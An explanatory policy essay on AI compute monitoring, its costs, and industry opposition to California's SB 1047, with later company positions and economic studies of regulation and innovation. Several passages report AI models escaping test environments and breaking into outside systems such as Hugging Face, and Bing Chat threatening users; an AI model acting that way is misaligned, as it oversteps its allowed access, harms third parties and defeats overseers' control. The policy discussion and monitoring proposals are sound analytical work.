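# Industry Opposition to AI Monitoring Rules: What Monitoring Costs Innovation and How to Target Strict Rules

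## What is AI monitoring, and what kinds of cost can it impose?

AI monitoring is the collection of information, by a government or on its behalf, about how companies develop and run advanced AI systems. Measures range from the lightest, a form that a company files when it trains a large model, to the heaviest, a chip function that limits what the chip will do. The United States and the European Union adopted versions of AI monitoring in 2023 and 2024. Companies that build models, rent out computing power or sell chips have opposed many such rules, often arguing that monitoring slows innovation. Whether they are right depends largely on which measure and which cost they mean.

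An AI regulator wants to know who is training a powerful model, which chips they are using, how many, and in what country. It also wants to know what the company has done to find out whether the model is dangerous and to stop thieves from copying it. Other rules have little force without this information. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that a state can punish a company for skipping a mandatory safety measure only if the authorities know that the company skipped it.

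Developers build AI models from data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Compute is the easiest of the three to monitor because it comes from physical chips, while data and algorithms are files that anyone can copy. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips working together, usually in a large data centre with a heavy power supply, so outsiders can find the site. The owner of the chips can also refuse access to them, and people can count the calculations they perform.

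Few companies control the supply of AI chips, too. Sastry and colleagues reported in 2024 that TSMC of Taiwan made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. They also reported that Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs, the processors that do most AI training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware and models, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

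Companies often rent the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on and rent the rest from cloud providers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Their cloud providers therefore already know how many chips each developer uses and for how many hours, because they need this information for billing.

### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The law review article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens it to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to the car's speed. The speed of a chip is its operations per second, and the usual estimate of the distance multiplies four numbers:

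training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds of training

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend much of their time waiting for data or for an earlier step to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, puts utilisation between 20% and 60% for language models. It gives the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip as close to 10^15 operations per second, and the usual length of a leading training run as two to four months.

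A cluster of 100,000 H100s, the size that Elon Musk's company xAI reached in Memphis in July 2024, would perform about 10^26 operations in 29 days (about 2.5 million seconds) at 40% utilisation. The calculation is 10^5 chips × 10^15 operations per second per chip × 0.4 × 2.5 × 10^6 seconds.

A developer can also estimate training compute from the number of parameters (the numbers in the model that training adjusts) and the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Each token takes roughly two operations per parameter when it passes forward through the model and four more when the correction passes back, so training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens needs about 7.5 × 10^22 operations. The developer normally settles both figures before training begins, so it can tell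 in advance whether a run will exceed a legal compute threshold.

Which computation belongs in the total is less obvious. Under an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer that has another model write 100 training examples and keeps the best ten should count the computation used for all 100, unless the data are publicly accessible. The guidelines exclude safety tests and failed experiments. Erben and colleagues would also exclude the computation used to generate such data, though they concede that the preamble to the EU's AI Act supports including it. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, would count only the main training run, arguing that later fine-tuning usually adds about 1%. That was a fair description in 2024, but a year later Erben and colleagues found it harder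 to separate the main run from what comes after it.

Laws use these totals as compute thresholds, above which a duty applies. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Executive Order 14110 set the American threshold at 10^26 in October 2023, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

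Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, an older chip than the H100, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, it would take about a thousand years to perform 10^25 operations and ten thousand years to perform 10^26.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. It puts xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, at 4.6 × 10^26, the first model it placed above 10^26. By mid-2025, its list of models at or above 10^25 had 33 entries. Many entries are rough, because where a developer discloses little, Epoch AI infers the compute from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI projects around 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April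 that observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months, and that the European Commission had not committed to raising that threshold.

A training run of 10^25 operations marked the frontier in 2023 but no longer does. Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI had compute equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s. If OpenAI could use all of it for one training run at 40% utilisation, it would pass 10^25 in roughly four hours and 10^26 in under two days. It would not do so in practice, because about half of its compute in 2025 went to serving users. For nearly everyone else, 10^25 operations is still a very large amount of compute. Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch AI places at about 3.4 × 10^25, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. A threshold at that level leaves out university laboratories and most small companies. *The Role of Compute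 Thresholds for AI Governance* counts this among the main advantages of such a threshold.

Training compute does not measure danger. A small model built for a hazardous purpose can be more dangerous than a large one, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. Heim and Koessler therefore treat a compute threshold as a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look, with safeguards chosen on the basis of later tests.

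### The measures, from least to most intrusive

The order here follows how far the state, or somebody acting for it, reaches into a company's own affairs and machines.

Compute reporting is the narrowest form of monitoring. A developer or data centre owner tells the government that a large training run or cluster exists. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report the location and computing power of each large cluster, and a 2024 federal proposal would have set out the details of this duty in regulations.

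Customer identification requires cloud providers to establish who rents their computing power, including the real owners of any corporate customer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal under which providers would also add up each customer's chip-hours and note when the total nears a threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data.

Published safety plans and incident reports cover a company's conduct. A frontier developer publishes a safety plan explaining how it tests its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. It files an incident report with a regulator after a serious failure.

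In an independent audit, an outside body checks whether a developer follows its safety commitments, or whether those commitments are sufficient. Auditors may read internal documents, question staff and test the model. The most demanding scheme Ansari discusses would also involve visiting data centres at short notice and destroying sample chips to see what is in them. Its designers do not consider it feasible yet.

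Location verification monitors the chip itself by checking where it is. In the version closest to use, a trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds or less, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Repeating the test from servers in different places narrows down the chip's location. The US Congress considered location verification in the Chip Security Act.

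Hardware-enabled mechanisms go furthest, because they measure, prove or restrict what the chip does. A chip might count its own operations, or use remote attestation, a cryptographic proof of its identity and configuration that a distant party can check. It might also need a licence that somebody has to renew. In one design Ansari reviews, a chip with a lapsed licence drops to 1% of its normal performance.

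The most intrusive measures are mostly the least ready, except for physical inspection. Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms by technical maturity and finds that cloud billing records and visits to data centres are usable now, while metering on the chip still needs research. He cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, with another four years before enough of the new chips are in use.

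### Five kinds of cost

When a company calls one of these measures costly, it may mean any of five things.

The costs of monitoring can include paperwork, meaning the hours that lawyers, engineers and managers spend working out what the law requires, preparing the figures and filing them. Developers do most of this work, while cloud providers do the paperwork for customer identification. The government also pays, because reports are useful only if it employs someone who can understand them. Much of the burden is a fixed compliance cost, which does not grow with the size of the firm. A developer with 50 employees needs about as long to estimate the compute of a training run as one with 5,000, and has fewer people to spare for it.

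Engineering work means building whatever a measure needs to function. Even the four-factor calculation above can require some. Erben and colleagues propose that the developer log chip utilisation for the entire run so that an outsider can verify the calculation, but they note that when several jobs share a chip, current tools cannot separate each job's utilisation. A developer or cloud provider pays for this record-keeping. For location verification and hardware-enabled mechanisms, much of the work moves to the chipmaker, which has to design and test the function and support it for as long as the chips remain in service.

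Delay is the time a product waits because of a rule. A test that a company must finish before release can cause delay, but a notice it files while training continues need not. During a delay, the developer loses revenue and may lose its lead over a competitor, and its customers go without the better product. The developer also has to keep paying its bills. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, or nearly $1 billion a week, according to Epoch AI. A late model does not waste all of that, since the same chips can keep serving the old one. Chipmakers face longer delays, because a change to a chip's circuitry has to wait for a new design.

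Monitoring can also expose secrets or create new security weaknesses. Sastry and colleagues list the leakage of sensitive commercial and strategic information among the risks of governing compute. A competitor can learn something about a developer's plans from the size of a training run, and a foreign intelligence service would be interested in a government file on the country's largest clusters, so the state shares this risk with the companies. EU law requires the European Commission to keep the trade secrets it obtains confidential, which lowers the risk as long as the Commission's own security is sound. If the monitoring mechanism is inside a chip, an attacker might take it over. Ansari cites Intel's SGX, a sealed area of the processor meant to be safe even from the machine's owner, in which researchers repeatedly found vulnerabilities. Chipmakers would be held responsible for such a flaw,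 but the harm would fall on the customers who run their work on the chips.

Cloud providers and chipmakers lose sales when a rule leads buyers to go elsewhere. A cloud customer who does not want to be identified can rent from a provider in a country that does not require it. A foreign government may refuse chips that another state could switch off remotely, and Ansari expects many states to find such a power unacceptable. The state that made the rule also loses the ability to monitor or control the computing power these buyers use, because its own companies no longer supply it.

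The company that first pays for monitoring may pass the cost on to its customers. A chipmaker can raise the price of its chips to cover an extra monitoring function, a cloud provider can then raise its hourly rates, and a developer can raise its subscription price. How much of the cost each company can pass on depends on how easily its customers can switch to another seller.

### Design standards and performance standards

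The wording of a rule can change how much it costs to achieve the same aim. For example, a building code might require every stairwell door to be solid oak, 44 millimetres thick. This is a design standard, which prescribes how to make the product. The code could instead set a performance standard, which prescribes the result and leaves the method to the company, by requiring the door to hold back a fire for 30 minutes. An inspector can check the oak door with a tape measure, but a manufacturer who invents a lighter, cheaper door of equal strength isn't allowed to sell it. The 30-minute rule allows the new door, but someone has to burn a sample to test it.

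Monitoring rules come in both forms. A law could require a particular security module in every exported AI chip, or it could require the exporter to be able to confirm which country the chip is in. The Commission's guidance on counting training compute is a small-scale performance standard. Providers may estimate compute by any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30%, and they must write down their assumptions.

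## What do companies and others say monitoring does to innovation?

Opponents of AI monitoring make five general arguments: that it takes engineers away from research, shuts out start-ups, does not fit open-source models, lets China take the lead in AI, and comes before anyone has shown the risks to be real. Each argument is much stronger against some measures than against others.

Opponents used all five arguments in 2024 against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write a safety plan, test each model before release and hire an outside auditor. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The companies' positions have since diverged, and OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, now wants Congress to pass mandatory rules.

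### Compliance takes engineers away from research

Darren Kimura runs AI Squared, a company specialising in AI control systems. He said that new rules call for staff, technology, internal policies and committees to review them, and that "all of these things slow down development" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

OpenAI's recent experience supports him. In July 2026 two of its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then tightened security around models in training and testing. It says the work took a lot of computing power and engineering, and delayed its frontier research.

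This is good evidence that safeguards can take a lot of work, but weaker evidence about how much a law would slow a company, since OpenAI did the work after its own accident and not because a statute required it. A rule slows a company only if it requires work the company would not have done anyway, and only if the people doing that work would otherwise have been doing research. An engineer who spends a year building a monitoring system might hold up a training run, but a lawyer who spends a week on a filing does not.

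State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, relied on the first of these conditions. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) pointed out that the large labs had already publicly promised to do the safety testing his bill would require. If they meant it, the bill would have cost them little, but it would also have changed little. In a statement his office published after the veto, Wiener answered that nobody can enforce a voluntary commitment. That makes sense, but it means the rule starts to cost a company real money when the company would like to drop its promise. Supporters therefore can't claim that the rule costs a company almost nothing and, at the same time, makes that company much safer.

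The argument applies mainly to safety plans, audits and the continuous monitoring of models in training. It has little force against compute reporting, because a developer normally knows roughly how much compute a run will take before it starts. (How often the developer must report is a separate complaint.)

### Fixed costs shut out start-ups

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has stakes in nearly 100 AI companies. In a letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote that large software companies have "armies of lawyers" while start-ups would have to pay outside counsel, and that even well-funded start-ups spend most of their money on compute. Its partner Anjney Midha called the bill a "regressive tax" on start-ups, according to *Microsoft and a16z set aside differences* (2024).

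Fixed compliance costs do weigh more heavily on smaller companies. A cost of $2 million a year would take 10% of a $20 million budget but only 0.01% of a $20 billion one.

However, a rule burdens small developers only if it covers them. Wiener replied that SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Andreessen Horowitz answered that several start-ups it funds had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. A start-up can raise that much without spending $100 million on one model, but a few young companies do compete at that level, and a threshold does not exempt them. Among the companies above any threshold, a fixed cost is still the greatest burden for the smallest.

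Start-ups below the threshold could also suffer indirectly. Andreessen Horowitz noted that a business built on another company's model would lose access to that model if the state forced its developer to shut it down.

These objections are strongest against rules with no size threshold. They also apply to customer identification if a small cloud provider has to run the same checks as Amazon. SB 1047 avoided that problem by applying its customer checks only to clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, about 100,000 H100 chips at full speed.

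### Duties on developers do not fit open-source models

Anyone can download, modify and run an open-source AI model, because its developer has published the trained parameters, or weights. In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*, the Center for Data Innovation objected that the 2024 federal proposal would require reports on who owned and possessed a model's weights and how they protected them. Perhaps nobody can provide that information for a project with informal contributors in several countries. The Center feared that such requirements would discourage people from contributing, although it accepted that collecting data on the AI industry would help the government.

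A high compute threshold removes most of this worry. Judging by the apparent cost of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a training run of 10^26 operations would have cost around $100 million in early 2025. A developer that can spend that much can also handle the paperwork, and loose groups of volunteers do not train models at that scale.

Open-source developers have a better case about what happens after release. The developer of a closed model can watch how customers use it, improve its safeguards or withdraw it, but an open-source developer can do none of these things once people have downloaded the model. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care that "derivatives" of their models, including some copies altered by other people, did not create an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. A developer that published its weights would have had to answer for changes it couldn't see. This is an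 extra burden on open-source developers, but it arises because nobody can recall a downloaded model, which is also what worries supporters of regulation.

The objection therefore concerns safety plans, incident reports and audits of safeguards. Compute reporting, customer identification and measures built into chips operate during training, so they work the same way whatever the developer later does with the weights.

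### Rules at home hand the lead to China

Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that Chinese companies were catching up fast and that this was the worst time to put new burdens on American ones. Its campaign website claimed that SB 1047 would let China take the lead, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the United States needed clear federal rules to keep its advantage over rivals such as China, as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* reported.

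A rule could end the United States' lead only if it delayed American developers by a significant share of that lead while Chinese developers faced no similar delay. Filing a form while training continues causes no delay. A three-month test before release would matter a great deal if the lead were six months, and much less if it were three years. Opponents of SB 1047 also warned that companies would leave California, but those that moved to another state, such as Texas, would still be American companies.

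China regulates AI too. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025 and found that China already required developers to register models, while the United States had only proposed this. The comparison does not show how much the Chinese rules slow anyone down, so it weakens the argument but does not refute it.

Some safety rules could even protect a lead over China. SB 1047 would have required developers to defend their models against "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled attackers with large resources, such as foreign intelligence services. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of the whole training run without paying for it. The China argument is strongest against long tests before release and against chip rules that send foreign buyers to another supplier.

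### It is too early to regulate

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called SB 1047 "premature". The House Science Committee Democrats objected in a letter to the speaker of the California Assembly that AI safety was an unsolved problem and that the standards, benchmarks and tests the bill relied on were badly underdeveloped. In another letter, which Casper and colleagues quote, Representative Zoe Lofgren and others wrote that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wanted governments to keep to existing rules until researchers understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of ordinary computer systems.

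Waiting is sensible if the evidence will arrive anyway, if acting early is expensive or hard to undo, and if little goes wrong in the meantime. Casper and colleagues dispute that the evidence will arrive anyway. Developers hold much of it and have good reasons to withhold it. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the product but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers also advise companies to be careful about putting known dangers in writing, because opponents may use the documents in court.

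Casper and colleagues distinguish "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI systems, from "process" regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. The researchers accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to go ahead with a process rule, since the rule will produce the evidence that critics say is missing.

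Casper and colleagues' main example is registration, which requires a developer to tell the government that a system exists if its training run passes a compute or cost threshold. If legislators set the threshold in the wrong place, some companies do unnecessary paperwork, a downside the paper calls "practically negligible" compared with the risks of AI. Casper and colleagues list 14 further goals, including internal risk assessments, records of compute use, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count, as of February 2025 the United States had put one of the 15 into practice, by setting up a government AI institute.

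They did not measure the cost of registration, and they compared it with all of AI's risks rather than the much smaller part that a register would remove. This hardly matters for registration, because a short form costs so little, but it matters more for other items on their list. An independent risk assessment of a frontier model costs much more than a form, and its value depends on the same tests that the House Democrats called underdeveloped. The argument that it is too early to regulate is weak against compute reporting but fairly good against letting a regulator block a model because of an immature test.

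Companies also fear that reporting will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if legislators concluded from the reports that stricter rules were necessary. They are right, but this will not reassure a company that expects its reports to look bad.

The argument has also become somewhat weaker since 2024. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) describes several incidents in which models from OpenAI and other developers got into outside systems during testing. These incidents show that developers can lose control of a model during testing, although breaking into a website is far less serious than causing mass casualties.

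### The campaign against SB 1047

The final text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. Wiener wrote in July 2024 that no publicly released model had reached 10^26 operations, and the first model that Epoch AI places above that level came out in February 2025. The bill therefore probably would not have covered any model on the market when Newsom vetoed it.

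Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a redacted safety plan. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026 it would have needed an annual independent audit. It had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. Cloud providers had to identify any customer renting enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut that customer off.

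The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the training compute, and 30% for a later violation. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, the maximum penalty would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for a later one.

Most of these duties were process regulation, as Casper and colleagues use the term, but the ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model was substantive. This helps explain why the bill provoked more opposition than a reporting rule might have.

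Opponents made some claims that were wrong from the start and others that legislators overtook by amending the bill in August.

| What opponents said | What the final text provided |
|---|---|
| Developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse (Y Combinator, a start-up investor, quoted by Transformer) | An annual compliance statement signed by a senior officer, with no perjury clause |
| Anyone who modified a covered model would come under the law (Andreessen Horowitz) | A company that fine-tuned a covered model became a "developer" only above 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million |
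| Developers would need a "kill switch" even for models outside their control (Andreessen Horowitz) | A shutdown duty limited to training and to models and copies the developer controlled |
| Competitors could obtain secrets with a public records request (Andreessen Horowitz) | An exemption from the public records law for safety plans and audit reports given to the attorney general |
| Nobody knew what "reasonable assurance" of safety meant (Andreessen Horowitz) | A duty of "reasonable care", with four factors for judging it |

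The jail claim had some basis, because the July version of SB 1047 made developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. a16z's *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha* warned that a developer could go to jail for misrepresenting a model's capabilities, which was closer to the bill's text than Y Combinator's claim. Wiener replied that perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so an honest mistake would not count.

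The critics had a better point about vagueness. *California's proposed AI safety law puts developers at risk* asked how a developer could swear that its protections were "appropriate" when leading researchers disagreed about which protections were. Andreessen Horowitz predicted that lawyers would tell their clients to list every danger they could think of, which would make the reports less useful. Removing the perjury clause only reduced this problem, because an officer still had to sign an assessment of very uncertain risks.

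Andreessen Horowitz also predicted that the compute threshold would soon catch many start-ups. It cited an estimate that the compute used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year, and noted that the definition of a supercomputer in 1990s export controls would now include a smartphone. It was right about compute, since Epoch AI expects the number of models above 10^26 operations to rise quickly. But SB 1047 also required that training cost more than $100 million, and the state could not lower that figure by regulation. As chips improve, 10^26 operations become cheaper, and a model trained with them would no longer be covered once they cost less than $100 million. The smartphone comparison works better against thresholds based on compute alone, such as those in the AI Act and the revoked executive order.

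The campaigners disagreed about what a typical start-up does. Andreessen Horowitz worried about start-ups that modify other companies' models. Chamber of Progress complained in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that the bill favoured modified models, which the group associated with large companies, over the frontier models that start-ups use.

Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* lists the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the bill's supporters, along with the Center for AI Safety. After getting many of the amendments it had asked for, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. OpenAI wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state. ThePrint reported that Google and Meta also wrote to Wiener with concerns, and that Meta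 warned the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave rather different reasons for his veto, objecting mainly that the bill chose which models to regulate by their size and cost. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

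In his veto message, Newsom briefly mentioned the danger to innovation but did not mention start-ups, open-source models or China. He disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve, and thought a California-only law might well be justified if Congress did nothing. A governor chooses which reasons to publish, so the message doesn't rule out that the campaign against the bill influenced him. CalChamber (2024), California's chamber of commerce, welcomed the veto and said the bill would have stifled innovation.

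### Where the companies stand in late 2026

OpenAI has changed its position the most. OpenAI (2025) was still warning Newsom that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety". In June 2026, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a federal framework modelled on the state laws passed by then. In August, after the Hugging Face break-in, the company asked California to extend its 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, to require monitoring of models during training and testing.

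On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, asked for common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and clear rules on reporting incidents (Lehane, 2026). Developers would have to watch for models pursuing goals against human intentions, and warn any organisation whose systems their models broke into. Lehane would apply the frontier safety rules to a "handful" of well-resourced laboratories and exempt start-ups and researchers far from the frontier. He does not want the rules used to restrict open-source models.

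Lehane also endorsed four California bills, including one on independent safety assessors and one on standards for AI auditors. He admitted that OpenAI had earlier declined to back some of them. He lists SB 53 among the laws OpenAI has supported, but Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company lobbied against it in 2025.

Anthropic wants binding rules too. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which cites Politico, the company was showing a draft federal bill to members of Congress in October 2026. Under the bill, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model if a catastrophe was foreseeable and imminent, meaning over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers would test their models and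 pay registered outside evaluators to assess them. The bill would also override some state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House.

In 2024, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 in letters to Wiener. That November, the leaders of Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz published a joint statement opposing regulation that they said would hurt start-ups. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce accepted that government had a role in regulating AI but thought SB 1047 would duplicate federal work. OpenAI reversed its position in about a year, so the 2024 statements are a poor guide to what these organisations want now.

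In June 2026 the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that some industry groups opposed a draft federal AI bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, as did some civil society and labour groups.

Small developers have often relied on others to speak for them. Y Combinator organised a letter from start-ups in 2024. *Open Letter*, a petition to veto SB 1047, predicted that the bill would stifle open-source development and discourage small businesses. In 2026 Kimura also worried that OpenAI's proposals for California would push costs onto independent developers and "smaller upstarts" if legislators eventually extended the proposals to more companies.

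### Who gains from a rule?

A company may oppose a rule because it is expensive, or favour an expensive rule because rivals will find the cost harder to bear, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs. Either motive is a reason to check the company's factual claims, though neither shows whether they are true.

Midha described SB 1047 as "blatant regulatory capture" by large technology companies, meaning the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to control. That claim was hard to reconcile with the companies' own positions, since OpenAI, Google and Meta all objected to the bill and Anthropic gave it only hesitant support.

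The charge is more plausible in 2026 because OpenAI is asking the state to require monitoring that it has already paid to build. OpenAI says it now monitors everything its Astra model does, including the model's written reasoning. A law requiring similar monitoring would add little to OpenAI's costs, while a new competitor would have to pay for the whole system. Limiting the law to a handful of laboratories would protect most start-ups, but a young company would have to start paying for monitoring just as it became a threat to the leaders. Kimura thinks the rules could give OpenAI a "moat" against competitors and still be necessary.

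Opponents also have interests. Andreessen Horowitz invests in the start-ups and open-source developers it defends. Casper and colleagues found that an article calling for strong evidence before any "highly committal" AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom had industry ties that the article did not list. A company that prefers federal rules to state ones may want a single clear standard, or it may expect Congress to do nothing. Two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, accused OpenAI of bad faith on this point in 2024, and OpenAI said they had mischaracterised its position, according to Digital Trends. OpenAI has since supported state bills while Congress delays, which counts against the accusation, although the four it endorsed in September had already passed the legislature.

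A company's response to amendments can help separate these motives. If its objection is cost, its opposition should soften when legislators reduce the cost, as Anthropic's did in August 2024. A company that keeps the same objection after legislators have dealt with it probably has another reason. A developer that says compliance will take engineers from research could also use staffing records to show how many it moved after a similar law took effect.

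The best evidence that a company asking for regulation is sincere would be its support for a rule that burdens it more than its rivals. Support for requiring safeguards it already has isn't good evidence, because a company would recommend them whether it believed in them or wanted to keep competitors out. Lehane has called for shared standards on when developers should slow down or stop. A specific limit such as this would constrain the leading developer first, so OpenAI's willingness to support one before it knows who will reach it would be better evidence of its motives than its requests so far. The amendments it seeks in private would also be useful evidence, particularly if they weakened the rules it endorses in public.

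## Does regulation reduce innovation, on the evidence so far?

Regulation can reduce innovation. One careful study of French labour law estimates the loss at about 6%, nearly all of it in minor inventions. Studies of the EU's privacy law report larger effects, but their evidence is weaker. None of this research measures the effect of an AI rule on AI development, and most of it concerns companies far smaller than a frontier developer.

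### How a rule changes a company's decisions

A fixed compliance cost mainly affects whether a company enters or stays in a market. A cost that starts at a size threshold affects whether a company grows past it. A delay before sale affects which products are worth developing.

Suppose a law costs every AI company $1.25 million a year (these figures are invented). A start-up with 20 employees, $6 million in revenue and $5 million in costs makes a profit of $1 million, which the law turns into a loss of $250,000. To pay for compliance out of its existing budget, the start-up would have to do without five employees. For a firm with $10 billion in revenue and $2 billion in profit, the same $1.25 million is about 0.06% of profit, so it has no reason to cancel anything.

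Now suppose the law covers only companies with more than 20 employees, and each new employee would add $100,000 to the start-up's profit. At 20 employees, hiring one more would leave the start-up $1.15 million worse off, and it would have to hire at least 13 to come out ahead. It will probably stay at 20 until it has a product good enough to justify a large expansion.

The cost of a delay grows with the product's revenue. If the start-up has to wait three months for approval of its only product, it loses $1.5 million in revenue and still has to pay its staff. If the large firm has to hold back a product that earns $1 billion a year for three months, it loses $250 million, or 200 times what it pays for compliance. Some of that revenue may arrive later, but not if a competitor makes the product obsolete on the same date as it would have without the delay.

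Wu and Liu (2023), in *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization*, ran a similar calculation, raising a company's fixed compliance cost from $200,000 to $600,000 a year. The operating margin fell from 13% to −7% for a company with $2 million in revenue, but only from 22% to 20% for one with $20 million.

Wu and Liu, who run the self-driving vehicle start-up PerceptIn, published some of its actual costs. One European city asked PerceptIn for a plan to reduce risks in 40 scenarios. The company had budgeted 20 working days and $10,000 for the regulatory process, but it took 400 days and cost $200,000. On average, compliance cost $344,000 per project, compared with about $150,000 for research and development.

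These are one company's figures, reported by its own executives, for vehicles on public streets. Wu and Liu also blame the lack of a standard procedure, since each answer they gave the city led to more questions. Their experience therefore counts against vague rules at least as much as against strict ones.

### French firms just below 50 employees

When French companies reach 50 employees, they must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative, among many other new duties. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) uses this threshold to measure how the prospect of regulation affects invention. It matches tax records with patents for 182,347 firms between 1994 and 2007.

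In the French data, the share of firms with a patent rises steadily with size until just below 50 employees, where it drops. Above the 50-employee threshold it rises again, but more slowly.

That pattern could have other causes, so the economists ran a second test on 20,640 manufacturers that exported. They measured how patenting changed when foreign demand for a firm's products grew for reasons outside its control, such as a boom in car sales in China. On average, a 10% larger market led to about 1.1% more patents. Patenting increased much less at firms with 45 to 49 employees, as one would expect if those firms were reluctant to grow.

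Their model explains why the effect is concentrated there. A firm grows by inventing new products, and the law acts as a tax, at rate t, on the profits of every firm at or above the threshold. To a firm already above it, a new product is worth (1 − t) times what it would be worth without the law. A firm that crosses the threshold because of the new product also starts paying tax on its old products. For that firm, the value of the new product is multiplied by

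1 − (t × n)

where n is the number of products the firm would then have. Aghion and colleagues estimate t at 2.6%, and in their model a firm reaches 50 employees with about 14 products. The new product is therefore worth 2.6% less to a firm above the threshold, but about 36% less to a firm just below it. With their assumption about how research spending turns into inventions, innovation varies with the square of this value. It falls by about 5% above the threshold and by about 60% just below.

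The economists calculated the tax, t, from the data. Patents rise with firm size above 50 employees at 0.949 times the rate below 50. The square root of 0.949 is 0.974, so t is 1 − 0.974, or 2.6%.

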